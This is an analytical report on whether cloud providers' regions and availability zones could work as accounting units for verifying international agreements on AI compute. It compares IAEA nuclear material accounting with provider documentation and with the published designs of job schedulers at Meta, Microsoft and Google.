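# Cloud regions and availability zones as accounting units for AI compute

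## What an accounting unit has to do, and what regions and zones are

Cloud companies rent out computers in data centers around the world, which they group into regions and availability zones. A customer renting a machine from Google in Taiwan, for example, chooses the region asia-east1 and then a zone inside it, such as asia-east1-a. Many of the chips that train and run AI models are in these regions and zones. If governments ever agree to declare such chips and let others check the declarations, they might use the region as the accounting unit, since it already has a name and an approximate location. Whether that would work depends on what an accounting unit has to do, a question nuclear inspectors have had a working answer to since the early 1970s.

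### Why an agreement might count compute

An agreement to limit AI development needs something that outsiders can count. AI chips suit this because they are physical objects made in a small number of factories, while ideas and code copy easily and leave little trace. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments can be confident nobody is running a dangerous project in secret if they can account for nearly all AI chips and confirm that those chips are being used for something permitted. Monitoring the counted chips closely does not make up for chips missing from the count.

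Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state that holds back alone may put itself at a strategic disadvantage, so it will hesitate unless it can confirm that its rivals are holding back too. Part of confirming this is showing that no known data center has been doing undeclared work, and a unit of account matters most for this part.

Nobody currently has a full count of frontier AI chips by location. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports figures from the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of these chips at 20.2 million. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them to an owning company, but the facilities it identified house only 15 percent, or about 3 million. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more. Still, the gap between the two figures shows that it is much easier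 to learn who owns a chip than which building it is in.

### The nuclear model

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) mix of bookkeeping, inspection and surveillance as a frequent reference point in writing about checking AI agreements, but warns that physical inspection takes a lot of labor and cannot be continuous. The agency's inspectors verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and good bookkeeping lets them do this with a limited number of visits.

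The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, is the template for safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and sets out the rules for nuclear material accounting. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the agency checks them with its own measurements. For each material balance area, the agency then reports how much material it could not account for over a given period and how accurate that figure is.

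Paragraph 110 sets two conditions for an area. It must be possible to determine the quantity of nuclear material in every transfer into or out of the area, and to determine the stock inside "when necessary", by a procedure fixed in advance. Neither condition requires a physical boundary. *Selection of material balance areas and item control areas* (1975) describes a US rule that did require each area to be "an identifiable physical area", and that required a licensee to have enough areas to locate a loss.

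Under paragraph 46 of the IAEA template, the operator describes the areas it already uses, but the agency decides which areas count for its own purposes, using four criteria. The size of an area should fit how accurately a balance can be calculated there. The agency should use containment and surveillance (walls, seals, cameras) so that it can concentrate its measurements on a few points that all material has to pass. It may merge several areas, even at distinct sites, when it judges that this suits its verification needs. A state may also ask for a special area around a commercially sensitive process.

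The third criterion helps the case for regions. A unit may cover several buildings in different places, so a region does not fail merely because it is spread out. The IAEA's safeguards glossary even has a term, the catch-all material balance area, for a unit that covers many small locations in a state. Problems are more likely to come from who draws the boundaries. The agency's choice of areas goes into a detailed annex to the safeguards agreement, which changes only when the agency and the state both agree, and the state must report relevant changes to a facility early enough for the agency to adjust. A cloud company draws its own regions and can redraw them without anyone's consent.

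Once the lines are fixed, the arithmetic is simple. Opening stock plus receipts minus shipments should equal closing stock. The IAEA writes the difference as

$$\text{MUF} = (PB + X - Y) - PE$$

where MUF is "material unaccounted for", PB is the physical stock at the beginning of the period, X the sum of increases, Y the sum of decreases and PE the physical stock at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, that is, what ought to be there.

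Suppose the unit holds AI chips instead of uranium. It opens the month with 40,000 chips, receives 6,000 and ships 1,500, so the books should show 44,500. If inspectors count 44,500, the difference is zero. If they count 44,300, 200 chips are missing and somebody has to explain where they went. A count of 44,600 would be an equal problem, because 100 chips would have arrived without a record.

How seriously to take a small discrepancy depends on the material. The IAEA distinguishes facilities that hold discrete items, such as most reactors with their fuel assemblies, from those that handle material in bulk, such as powder or solution. Where inspectors can count and identify items, the balance should be exactly zero, and any other result points to a mistake or possibly diversion. A discrepancy is normal in bulk plants, and the agency expects an uncertainty of about 1 percent when it closes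 the balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant. Chips are discrete items, so AI compute is easier to account for in this respect than much of the nuclear fuel cycle, at least when the chip is what is being counted.

### Data centers, clusters, zones and regions

A data center is a building, or part of one, that mainly houses computer systems. There are tens of thousands worldwide, and Scher and Thiergart expect that only a small fraction house AI chips. A data center is useful to an inspector because it is a physical place, with an address, doors and a power supply, where a person can go and count the chips.

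A cluster is a set of machines in a data center that share networking, power and cooling and are managed together. One data center can hold several. Clusters matter because chips training a single model must exchange data constantly, and links within a cluster are much faster than links outside it. The uses of compute that worry governments usually need at least one big cluster. Baker and colleagues set their threshold for "large-scale" use at thousands of chips running for several months.

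An availability zone is a subdivision of a region that the provider designs to fail independently of the others. If a power cut or cooling fault takes down one zone, the rest should keep working, so careful customers run copies of important software in more than one. A zone may hold one data center or several. The provider groups machines that might fail together, which helps customers but has no particular connection with what an inspector could count.

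A region is a named grouping of data centers in one geographic area. The provider defines it and the customer chooses it, usually to be near its own users or to keep data in a certain country. Each company has its own definition, but Google Cloud's *Geography and regions* is unusually explicit in describing regions and zones as "logical abstractions of underlying physical resources". A region is an entry in the company's records that maps a name to some of its data centers, and the company can edit that entry without changing any machines.

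### Chips and chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart, like most writers, use "compute" for both the hardware and the operations it performs. The hardware is a stock, measured by the number of chips at a given time. The work is a flow, and a convenient unit for it is the chip-hour, which is one chip available for one hour. A region with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month, and any it doesn't use can't be saved for later.

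A treaty could limit either quantity. Koopmanschap and Barten note that negotiators can express a threshold as processing speed, in operations per second, or as a total number of operations. A limit on speed is in effect a limit on stock, which an inspector can check by counting chips and multiplying by their rated performance. A limit on total operations is a limit on flow, and an inspector can't check compliance with it by counting chips on a single day.

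The number of chips in a region and the computing available to its local users can change independently. If a foreign company books all 7.2 million chip-hours for the month, local users have no computing left, but an inspector would still count 10,000 chips in the region. If the provider instead moves all 10,000 chips to a neighboring region and keeps renting them to its local customers over the network, the stock falls to zero and the customers hardly notice.

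Chip-hours also give a rougher balance than chips. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips did, lets a verifier test the register, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. Suppose a verifier can confirm 6.5 million of the region's 7.2 million chip-hours. The remaining 0.7 million are too few for a forbidden training run that needs 5 million. But eight such regions would have 5.6 million unexplained chip-hours between them, enough for the run if someone could pool them. The work done in a chip-hour also varies. Baker and colleagues put the efficiency that training commonly reaches at around half of the theoretical maximum, so an operator who does better than the verifier assumes gets extra computing that the account doesn't record. In the IAEA's terms, chips are items and chip-hours are closer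 to bulk material.

### Five ways across a region's boundary

In a hardware move, someone physically carries chips into or out of a unit, as when a truck takes 2,000 chips from a building in Ohio to Iowa. Nuclear accounting was made for this kind of crossing. The stock goes down in one place and up in another, and the move involves a vehicle, a loading dock and usually some paperwork.

In a relabelling, the provider assigns machines or buildings to a different region, zone or pool without moving any chips. Suppose that, the day before the count, the provider of the unit with 44,500 chips reassigns a building holding 8,000 of them to the neighbouring region. If it records a shipment and a receipt, the books balance in both regions, but they show a shipment that never happened. If it records nothing, one region will be 8,000 chips short at the count and the other will have 8,000 too many. Nuclear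 accountants have met a mild form of this problem. When an operator renames a batch of material inside an area, the IAEA has a reporting code for the change, and the operator reports a decrease under the old name and a matching increase under the new one. That works because the area itself stays fixed, whereas a relabelling can change which region a whole building belongs to.

A workload move transfers a job, with its data and saved state, from one region to another. A training run might stop in Finland on Friday evening and resume in Belgium an hour later from the last saved copy of the model. Cloud customers routinely plan for something similar, since Google Cloud advises them to be ready to restart an application elsewhere if a whole region fails. The move doesn't change the stock of chips in either country, only which region's chip-hours the job uses.

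A spanning job uses chips in several buildings, zones or regions at once. For example, one training run might use 5,000 chips in each of four regions, with the four groups exchanging updates as they go. Each region's register would show a mid-sized job, and only someone who saw all four together would know that it was a 20,000-chip run. This is how leftover chip-hours in the account could add up to a violation, and it is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than data centers.

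Finally, remote use means that a customer in one place uses chips in another over a network. An engineer in Jakarta, for example, can rent chips in Oregon and send them work from a laptop. The job runs in Oregon, and only instructions and results travel. A count of chips in Indonesia would miss the computing power this engineer uses.

A check that catches one of these crossings can miss another. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, distinguish checks on where chips are, who uses them and what they are used for. A location check should catch the truck from Ohio, but it would not catch the engineer in Jakarta or a relabelling, because the chips are at the same address as before.

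Cloud transfers also differ from nuclear ones in who checks them. When one area ships a drum of uranium oxide to another, the receiver measures it again. If the shipper declared 100 kilograms and the receiver finds 95, the IAEA has the 5-kilogram difference on record, and its inspectors can also measure the drum themselves. A cloud company that moves work or labels between two of its own regions is both the shipper and the receiver, and quite possibly keeps the only log. So for each of the five crossings, we need to find out who would see it, from what record, and whether that record depends on the provider's word.

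## What the providers' own documents say about regions and zones

The easiest record of a region to obtain is its provider's public customer documentation, and a negotiator looking for ready-made accounting units would probably start there. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and the Chinese provider Alibaba Cloud all divide their capacity into regions and zones, but they mean rather different things by these words. A zone's name often does little to identify the buildings it refers to.

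### What each company promises

AWS had 123 zones in 39 regions in July 2026, according to its *Regions and Availability Zones*. The table below compares AWS's promises, taken from its list of zones and its *Availability Zones*, with those in Microsoft's *What are availability zones?*, Google Cloud's documentation and Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and zones*.

| Provider | Zones per region | Distance between zones | Power and cooling | Published location of a zone |
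|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | At least 3 | Up to about 100 km | Separate generators and cooling; separate substations by design | US state, or country elsewhere |
| Microsoft | None in some regions | Several km, usually within 100 km | Independent power, cooling and network | None for individual zones |
| Google Cloud | 3 or more | No figure | Design limits shared failures | City or county |
| Alibaba Cloud | 1 to 12 | No figure | Independent power; no mention of cooling | City, through the region's name |

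The exceptions matter more than the minimums for an agreement that uses the zone as its unit. Such an agreement would have nothing to count in an Azure region without zones. Google fits three zones into one or two data centers in Stockholm, Mexico, Osaka and Montreal, so at least two zones in each of those regions must share a building. An inspector could count every chip in such a building and still have to ask Google which zone each one belonged to. Alibaba Cloud's *Data security* states that every region has multiple physically independent zones, but the company lists only one zone each for Nanjing, Fuzhou and Wuhan.

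Nearly all of these promises are about failure, and outages and attacks in Paris and the Gulf have since tested them. Google Cloud words its promise modestly, saying that a zone "merely defines the expected boundary for the effect of a failure". A provider could keep every promise in the table and still reassign a building to a different zone next week, if its power and cooling suited the other buildings there.

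### Where Google puts its AI zones

Google also has AI zones, which it builds for large numbers of AI accelerators (graphics chips and Google's own TPUs) and places away from a region's ordinary zones. Google Cloud's *AI Zones* lists one in Lincoln, Nebraska, as part of the region us-central1, whose ordinary zones are in Council Bluffs, Iowa. Another is in Austin and belongs to the Dallas region, nearly 300 km away. That is about three times the greatest distance AWS and Microsoft describe between zones in a region.

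An AI zone could be even farther away. Google usually puts them within a "5ms radius" of its standard zones, according to Google Cloud's *TPU regions and zones*. Light travels about 200 km through optical fiber in a millisecond, so this allows up to 500 km if the figure is for a round trip and 1,000 km if it is one way. By August 2026, Google Cloud's *AI zones* also listed one in the Netherlands region, europe-west4. The May version of the list named a city for each AI zone, but the August version has a "geographic area" column, and the entry for the new zone is "Europe". The area within 500 km of the region's site at Eemshaven includes parts of Germany, Belgium and Denmark. Google doesn't indicate that the zone is outside the Netherlands, but neither the region's name nor the latency figure rules it out.

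These zones are also easy to miss. No one in an organization can see them until its administrator switches them on, and a program that asks Google for a list of locations gets them only if it sets an extra option. Google does this to keep ordinary software from running there by accident. A verifier who relied on Google Cloud's standard table of zones would find four for us-central1, all in Iowa, but not the one Google recommends for large-scale training.

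An AI zone's name has little to do with its location. In us-central1-ai1a, the final "a" means that the zone gets software updates on the same schedule as us-central1-a, its "parent zone" in Iowa.

### How a zone's name leads to a place

Customers tend to pick the first zone from a list. *Is your availability zone "1" equal to my "1"?* (chgeuer, 2022), a post on a Microsoft blog, explains that if "zone 1" meant the same buildings for every customer, those buildings would fill up while zone 3 stood nearly idle. AWS gives the same reason for not wanting everyone in zone "a". Both companies therefore shuffled the names, so one customer's first zone can be another's second or third.

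Suppose 900 customers each need one machine in a region with three zones, and 600 of them choose the first zone on their list while the rest split evenly between the other two. If every customer's list has the same order, the first zone gets 600 machines and the others get 150 each. If the provider shuffles the order for each customer, each physical zone gets about 300.

In its oldest regions, AWS shuffles which physical zone each zone name stands for in accounts opened before November 2025. When a customer with such an account requests a machine in us-west-2a, in Oregon, AWS looks up which physical zone that logical zone stands for in that account. In AWS's example, us-west-2a stands for the physical zone usw2-az2 and us-west-2b for usw2-az1, but another account could have the reverse.

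The code usw2-az2 is an AZ ID, which AWS builds from a shortened region code and a number. AWS says an AZ ID refers to the same physical location in every account, unlike a zone name. A customer can look up the AZ ID for each of its zone names, then find usw2-az2 in a public table that gives its location as Oregon. AWS doesn't tell the customer which buildings make up usw2-az2.

AWS has recently made this simpler. Accounts opened since November 2025 all get the same mapping of names to physical zones. A month after that change, AWS's *Amazon EC2 now supports Availability Zone ID across several EC2 APIs* (2025) announced that customers of EC2, its machine-rental service, could order machines, disks, capacity reservations and other resources directly by AZ ID. Before then, customers had to order by name and work out the match for each account. Older accounts keep their shuffled names, so the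 same name can still refer to different places for two customers. An AWS documentation site for Europe still describes random mapping for every account.

Microsoft assigns each Azure data center to a physical zone. When a customer opens a subscription, the account that holds its resources, Azure maps the subscription's logical zones 1, 2 and 3 to physical zones. According to chgeuer, this mapping never changes during the life of the subscription. The customer can retrieve it through an API.

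A second API, checkZonePeers, matches zone numbers across subscriptions. The caller names a region and some other subscriptions, and Azure returns a table showing which of their zones correspond to the caller's. In chgeuer's example, the caller's zone 2 is zone 3 in another subscription and zone 2 in a third. You could use the table to put a machine in the same zone as a partner's database.

For a verifier, checkZonePeers has two limits. The format in Microsoft's technical reference, *Subscriptions*, includes the region, zone numbers and subscription numbers, but no building or city. The caller also needs permission to read every subscription being compared. If the subscriptions belong to separate organizations, the same person must have an account with each one, and a single request can cover at most four organizations. So a verifier could learn that two cooperating companies were renting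 in the same physical zone, but nothing about a company that hadn't given it access.

Google used to describe a similar arrangement. Copies of an older version of its page on regions and zones survive, including Server24's *Regions & Zones*, which replaces Google's name with Server24's. Some private notes titled *Regions and Zones* also quote it. In this version, a zone runs on one or more clusters, and Google maps zones to clusters separately for each organization. Two companies renting in us-central1-a could therefore have been using different clusters, perhaps in different buildings.

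Google's current page retains only the general statement about "logical abstractions." Google may have removed the layer or just stopped describing it. The page also has nothing like an AZ ID that would let two customers compare their locations.

Alibaba Cloud describes no shuffling, and each of its zones has one ID for all customers. It runs separate regions for banks and for government in the same cities as its public ones. Beijing has a public region with 12 zones, a finance region with three and a government region with five. The finance region's zones are F, K and L, and the public region also has zones with those letters. The matching letters may mean that the zones share buildings, although Hangzhou's finance region has zones C and D, which its public region lacks. If the buildings are shared, an inspector who used regions as units could count the same chips twice, or would have to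 divide one building between two regions.

### How the boundary changes

Alibaba Cloud warns customers that they can't change a machine's region or zone after they buy it. That rule applies only to customers. Cloud providers do change what a region or zone contains, and they describe several ways of doing so.

When AWS has trouble expanding a zone, it calls the zone "constrained". It may stop customers from renting there unless they already have something in the zone, and it may eventually remove the zone from the list that new accounts see. AWS's public table lists three zones in Northern California, but newer accounts can use only two. On an archived page from January 2017, AWS was already telling new customers that they would get two zones there and four in Northern Virginia.

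Suppose each of the three Californian zones held 5,000 AI chips. A verifier who listed the zones from a new account would see only two, and so would expect 10,000 chips instead of 15,000, even though nobody had moved any chips. Checking the public table would correct the mistake only as long as AWS kept listing the third zone there.

A provider can also extend a region to a new place. AWS's Northern Virginia region has six zones, all in Virginia. In April 2025, AWS announced a seventh in Maryland, which it expected to open in 2026. In early September 2026, AWS still listed the zone as "Coming in 2026", and it does not appear to have announced an opening since. Once the zone opens, the Northern Virginia region will include chips in Maryland.

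For an international agreement, crossing a state line matters much less than crossing a national border would. Every region in AWS's table and in Google's standard table lies within a single country, so a government could declare the regions on its territory without splitting any with a neighbour. But this is just how the companies have arranged their regions, and no chip-counting rule requires it.

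A provider can also change which buildings a region or zone name covers. Google says it is expanding Stockholm, Mexico, Osaka and Montreal to at least three data centers each. Those regions already have three zones, so presumably at least one existing zone will get a new building, and some of that zone's machines may move. AWS likewise says, in its explanation of constrained zones, that zones "grow over time". AZ IDs are therefore of limited use for accounting. AWS calls them static, and they may well be, but if it adds a building to usw2-az2, the zone will have more chips under the same ID.

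Providers also close regions. Alibaba Cloud marks its Nanjing and Fuzhou regions as "Closing Down" without saying where the machines will go. They could be moved, relabelled as part of a larger region or scrapped, and nuclear material accounting would require a different entry for each.

The four companies' documents show that they decide which region and zone names exist, who sees them and which buildings they refer to, and that they have changed all three unilaterally. None of the companies documents reassigning an existing building from one region to another, which would be the clearest kind of relabelling.

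### Addresses, chip counts and change logs

None of the four providers gives the street addresses of its buildings in these documents. Google comes closest. It names a city or county for each standard zone, such as Changhua County in Taiwan, and refers readers to its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a security certification, for the full list of data center locations. Google also says it leases some of its data centers from other companies. This could help a verifier, because a landlord can confirm a building's location and tenant.

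AWS began to give a state or country for each zone because customers asked for it. It mentions financial and gaming companies that have to follow rules about where their equipment is, such as FanDuel, an American sports gaming company. AWS gives only as much detail as those customers need, and its list places the Maryland zone only by state. A trade press article, *Amazon to Expand Virginia Cloud Region into Maryland* (Oladimeji, 2025), reported that AWS was set to take space in the Quantum Frederick data center park. It also put the number of data centers in the existing Virginia region at "dozens", so the region's six zones must average several buildings each.

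No provider publishes the number of chips in a region or zone either. The closest is Google's table of the machine types offered in each zone, which shows, for instance, that customers can rent A4 machines, which carry AI accelerators, in one of the three Tokyo zones. The table helps rule places out, but a zone's entry is the same whether it has eight accelerators or 80,000. When AWS (2026) announced a fourth London zone in August, it said the zone would bring "next-generation AI and ML capacity" and named the accelerated machines on offer. An inspector tracking compute in London would have learned when a large addition arrived, but not how many chips it contained.

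AWS announces new zones with a date, and its competitors sometimes do too, but none of the four providers publishes a history of which buildings or clusters a zone has referred to. Old changes may show up only as gaps in the zone names. AWS's central Canadian region has zones numbered 1, 2 and 4. Alibaba Cloud's Shanghai region jumps from zone G to zone K, and its Qingdao region starts at B. The companies may have closed the missing zones, planned them but never opened them, or reserved the names for something else.

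Akamai, a smaller cloud company, goes further and posts dated notices when it closes a region to new customers. *Region Availability* has three, for Washington in February 2024, London in August 2024 and Jakarta in January 2025. Even this record is hard to rely on, because the table above the notices lists Washington and Jakarta as fully available to all users, and there is no notice of either reopening. Akamai may have reopened them without posting a notice, or it may not have updated the table. The notices also cover only who can rent in a region, not which buildings it contains.

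A verifier can largely trust the documents on whether zones are separate and whether AZ IDs are consistent between customers, because AWS has an incentive to get both right. Thousands of customers place their backups according to AZ IDs, and if AWS gave the same buildings two different IDs, a single fire could expose the error and lose the company many customers. But no customer loses anything if AWS adds a building to a zone without saying so, or if a region holds 50,000 chips when the public believes it holds 5,000. On points like these, which matter for closing a balance, the documents record what a provider intends and chooses to disclose, and a verifier who wants an independent record will have to find it elsewhere.

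## How schedulers move jobs between regions

The providers' customer documents cover where customers can place work, but include little about the work that providers place themselves. Engineers at Meta, Microsoft and Google have described some of that work in papers and blog posts about their schedulers, which are programs that keep a list of waiting jobs and assign each one to machines. A scheduler that covers several regions can move jobs between them all day, and a job's owner may never notice.

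### Meta's single queue

*MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account, describing the scheduler that places machine-learning jobs at Meta. Meta runs a private cloud, a set of data centers for its own use, which had tens of regions, much like those of a public cloud, and millions of machines when the paper came out. The network between regions has about a tenth of the capacity of the network between data centers within a region, so a job runs badly if its chips and data are in different regions.

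Meta's engineers used to choose regions by hand, as customers of public clouds do, and had to run each job in the region where they had stored its training data. Some regions filled up while others had spare GPUs. In the most crowded region, high-priority jobs needed 2.63 times as many GPUs as the region had.

With MAST, an engineer submits a job without naming a region. A global scheduler keeps one queue for the whole company. In each region, a regional scheduler finds machines that could run the next job. A cluster manager then starts the job on those machines and restarts it if a machine fails.

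The queue's order depends mostly on priority. Each team has a priority level and a GPU quota, and any jobs it submits after using up the quota get the lowest priority. Among jobs of equal priority, MAST favors those that have waited longest and those from teams that have used less than others.

The regional schedulers bid for the job at the head of the queue. Each one first checks whether its region has the job's data and the right type of GPU, and drops out if not. The others each plan how to run the job and score the plan. A plan scores best if the job fits on free machines. A plan that would interrupt other jobs scores better when those jobs are few, have low priority and have already run for a long time. The region with the highest score gets the job.

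Suppose a job needs 64 GPUs. Region A has no copy of its data, region B has 64 free GPUs, and region C would have to interrupt three experiments to make room. The scheduler sends the job to region B. If another job had taken B's free GPUs a minute earlier, the scheduler might well have chosen C. A verifier therefore could not have predicted where the job would run from the details of the job alone.

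Before MAST preempts a job, or interrupts it to free its machines, it saves a checkpoint, a copy of the job's state from which the job can continue later. The job then waits to be scheduled again. Each of Meta's workloads (a training job together with the jobs that prepare its data and test the result) is preempted once on average, although the most important may never be. Tens of thousands of workloads a day therefore lead to about 100,000 scheduling attempts a day, or 9 million in a 90-day reporting period.

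Most of these workloads are small. The median GPU workload uses 16 GPUs and runs for 20 minutes before it ends or MAST preempts it, and 99 percent use no more than 128. Runs like Meta's largest, which train language models on tens of thousands of GPUs, would matter more for an agreement. Choudhury and colleagues don't report how often those change regions. Such moves are probably rare, since the largest regional scheduler managed about 20,000 GPUs, and a run of that size could go only to another very large region where almost all the GPUs were idle or running lower-priority work.

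### Moving the data first

A region can only bid for a job if it already has the data, so Meta copies data between regions in advance. A program called Tetris plans the copies every day, which takes about five hours. It assigns each data table a home region, where new data arrives, and then chooses other regions to hold copies, either for disaster recovery or so that more regions can run popular jobs. The extra copies increase Meta's storage needs by 75 to 125 percent, which Choudhury and colleagues consider worthwhile because GPUs cost so much.

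Tetris doesn't require every region to have enough GPUs for its jobs, because Meta has too few GPUs for such a plan to exist. It adds a penalty for imbalance instead. For one type of GPU and one priority level, the penalty for region $r$ is

$$\left(\frac{D_r}{\sum D}-\frac{S_r}{\sum S}\right)^2 \times \text{sigmoid}\big(\max(0,\,D_r-S_r)\big)$$

where $D_r$ is the demand for GPU-hours in the region, $S_r$ is the supply, and the sums run over all regions. The first factor is zero when a region's share of the demand equals its share of the GPUs. The second is 0.5 when the region has enough GPUs and rises towards 1 as it becomes overloaded.

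If a region has 20 percent of the GPUs and 35 percent of the demand, the first factor in its penalty is the square of the 0.15 gap, or 0.0225. If the region is also severely overloaded, the full penalty is nearly that high. A region with 35 percent of the GPUs, 20 percent of the demand and GPUs to spare has a penalty of about 0.011. Tetris looks for a home region for each table that lowers the total cost, which also includes storage and network traffic. It plans only where data goes, but many jobs then run where their data is, so a workload can start to move hours before its job is queued.

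After Meta introduced automatic data placement in 2022, the ratio of demand to supply for high-priority jobs in the worst region fell from 2.63 to 0.98, and the standard deviation of the ratio across regions fell from 0.76 to 0.30. These figures compare the new system with engineers' choices at a single company, so we can't use them to predict how much another company would gain. They do show that a scheduler can even out the load across tens of regions without moving chips.

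MAST fills leftover GPUs with low-priority jobs and allocates 98 percent of available GPU-hours. In a region with 10,000 chips, that would leave only about 144,000 of the month's 7.2 million chip-hours unallocated. A large secret training run would not fit in that gap, so it would have to appear in the company's register under a false description. Allocated chips can still sit partly idle, for example while they wait for data from one another, so the 98 percent figure overstates how much work they do.

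Over 30 days, about 30 percent of workloads on MAST, Meta's scheduler, ran in more than one region. This is the best published figure for how often jobs cross regions, but it counts both workloads that moved partway through a run and recurring workloads whose separate runs took place in different regions. For example, a model that Meta retrains every day counts as having used two regions if it runs in Oregon on Monday and in Iowa on Tuesday, although neither job moved. The share of workloads that moved partway through a run is therefore probably well below 30 percent. No workload used two regions at once, because MAST keeps each one within a single region, unlike training runs that span several sites.

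### Machines that change pools

A regional scheduler at Meta searches only the region's dynamic clusters for machine learning, and another system, RAS, decides which machines are in them. Newell, Skarlatos and colleagues (2021) explain in *RAS* how it does this. They call the pools "reservations"; the term "dynamic clusters" came later, with MAST.

RAS starts from a list of every server in a region, which can be up to a million. For each server the list has the hardware, the location, the current pool and any faults. RAS also has a list of how much capacity each team has asked for. It then solves an optimization problem with a variable $x_{s,r}$ for each pair of server and pool, which is 1 if server $s$ belongs to pool $r$ and 0 if it doesn't. A server can belong to only one pool at a time. Each pool must also have enough capacity to survive the loss of any one main switchboard, the electrical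 unit that feeds a few thousand servers:

$$\sum_{s} V_{s,r}\,x_{s,r} \;-\; \max_{G}\sum_{s\in G} V_{s,r}\,x_{s,r} \;\ge\; C_r$$

Here $V_{s,r}$ is how useful server $s$ is to pool $r$, $G$ is the group of servers on one switchboard, and $C_r$ is the capacity the team asked for.

If a team needs 1,000 identical servers and Meta's RAS spreads them over five switchboards, it has to assign 1,250, because the failure of one switchboard could take away 250. With 20 switchboards, 1,053 are enough. So when Meta opens a new building, RAS can spread existing pools into it and release servers in the region's older buildings for other uses.

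Among the solutions that meet the requirements, RAS favors those that move few servers, and it penalizes moving a busy server ten times as heavily as moving an idle one. A second program then stops whatever is running on the server, cleans up the disk, adjusts the operating system and assigns the server to its new pool. The server stays in its rack, so an accountant would call this relabelling.

RAS repeats this every hour, according to Newell and colleagues, and takes half an hour on average to compute each solution. The later MAST paper gives 30 minutes as an example interval. Over a 90-day reporting period, RAS would redraw the pools 2,160 times if it ran hourly, or 4,320 times if it ran every 30 minutes. Most rounds reassign only a small share of the servers, but if half a percent of 300,000 servers moved each hour, that would still be 36,000 reassignments a day. An inspector who used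 dynamic clusters as the accounting unit would need to record a receipt and a shipment for each one.

These reassignments don't matter if the unit is the region, because RAS works on one region at a time and never assigns a server to another region. On this evidence, the region is a much more stable unit than the pool, at least at Meta.

Meta also has a database, called Resource Broker, that is close to the itemized list an inspector would want. It has an entry for each server in a region, which records the server's current pool, the pool RAS has chosen for it next, any planned downtime and whether the server is on loan. Loans are common because Meta keeps about 6 percent of its servers as spares and lends them to jobs such as offline machine-learning training until a failure occurs. A spare can therefore count towards one team's reserve while training another team's model.

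The Resource Broker would need some protection before an inspector could rely on it. In an emergency, Meta's engineers can write new assignments directly into the database without waiting for RAS to find a solution. The paper also describes the database as a store of the current state and doesn't mention a history of past assignments.

### Continuing a job exactly where it stopped

Two years before the MAST paper, *Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022) described a different kind of scheduler at Microsoft, designed to make every AI job movable, including jobs whose users never wrote code for saving their progress. Microsoft designed it to treat hundreds of thousands of chips around the world as one shared cluster.

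A running job is hard to move because its memory is full of references to particular chips that don't work on other machines. Singularity puts a program called a device proxy between the job and each chip. The job holds only stand-ins for the chip's internal references, and the proxy records what each one refers to. When the job moves, a new proxy at the destination maps the same stand-ins to a new chip.

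Next, all the job's workers have to stop at the same point. They constantly exchange data during training, so a worker that stopped too early would leave the others waiting for a message that never came. Singularity adds two small numbers to these exchanges. One shows whether a worker has received the order to stop, and the other shows whether it has detected that any worker has. When the second numbers add up to the number of workers, they can all stop safely. This takes at most two rounds of training.

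Singularity then copies the memory of the processors and the chips to Azure's storage service. The new machines download the copy and continue the job from the same instruction. Moving a language model with 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 32 GPUs took 72 seconds. Moving a model with 8 billion parameters took 141 seconds, including 98 seconds to upload and download about 175 gigabytes.

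These tests show that the method works on a few dozen chips of an older type. Shukla and colleagues don't report how far apart the two sets of machines were, so the timings are not evidence of moves between continents. They also don't report how often Microsoft moved jobs between regions in practice.

Singularity can also run a job on fewer GPUs. If 32 workers normally have a GPU each, it can put two on each of 16 GPUs, where they take turns. The job takes about twice as long, but its code still runs as 32 workers. An inspector who read only the customer's code or settings could overestimate the number of chips by a factor of two or more, or miss that the job had gone back to its full number of GPUs after the inspection.

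Customers don't need to know about any of this, which Shukla and colleagues present as an advantage. But customers whose jobs move automatically know only that the jobs finished, so they can't confirm where the jobs were supposed to run, as a customer who chose Finland could.

It is hard to tell how many companies have such a system. Choudhury and colleagues knew of no global scheduler for machine learning besides their own and Singularity, and they found too little detail about Singularity's scheduling to compare the two. *Task Scheduling in Geo-Distributed Computing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reviews many methods for assigning work across distant sites, but most are researchers' algorithms, and their publication isn't evidence that cloud companies use them.

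Meta's results also apply less well to public clouds, because Meta runs its own jobs on its own machines and can move them as it likes. Public-cloud customers who rent machines for training generally choose the region themselves, and may have a legal reason for choosing it. The cloud providers' own AI work is closer to Meta's case, and there is some evidence that Google moves such work between regions.

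### Work that follows the electricity

Google's best-documented reason for moving work is to use cleaner electricity. *Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters* (Radovanović, Koningstein et al., 2021) describes a system that plans each cluster's next day according to how clean the local power supply is likely to be. It sets an hourly limit on work that can wait up to 24 hours, including some machine learning. The limit doesn't apply to services such as Search or to machines that cloud customers rent.

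Suppose a cluster has 24,000 chip-hours of such work for the day. The system might allow 500 an hour during the eight dirtiest hours and 1,250 an hour during the other 16, which still adds up to 24,000. The work happens later in the day but in the same place, so the region's monthly account of chip-hours would be the same with or without the system.

Google's *We now do more computing where there's cleaner energy*, from May 2021, describes sending tasks to whichever data centers are expected to have the cleanest power in a given hour. Google began with media processing, such as converting videos uploaded to YouTube.

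Two years later, Google was using the same software to help power companies. Mehra and Hasegawa (2023), in *Supporting power grids with demand response at Google data centers*, explain that when a grid operator warns of a shortage, an algorithm generates hourly instructions for the affected data centers to postpone work that isn't urgent and, where possible, move some of it to a data center on a different grid. In the winter of 2022–23, Google cut its power use every evening at data centers in the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Finland and Denmark. Some of that work may have moved to another country for a few hours, but Mehra and Hasegawa don't say how much.

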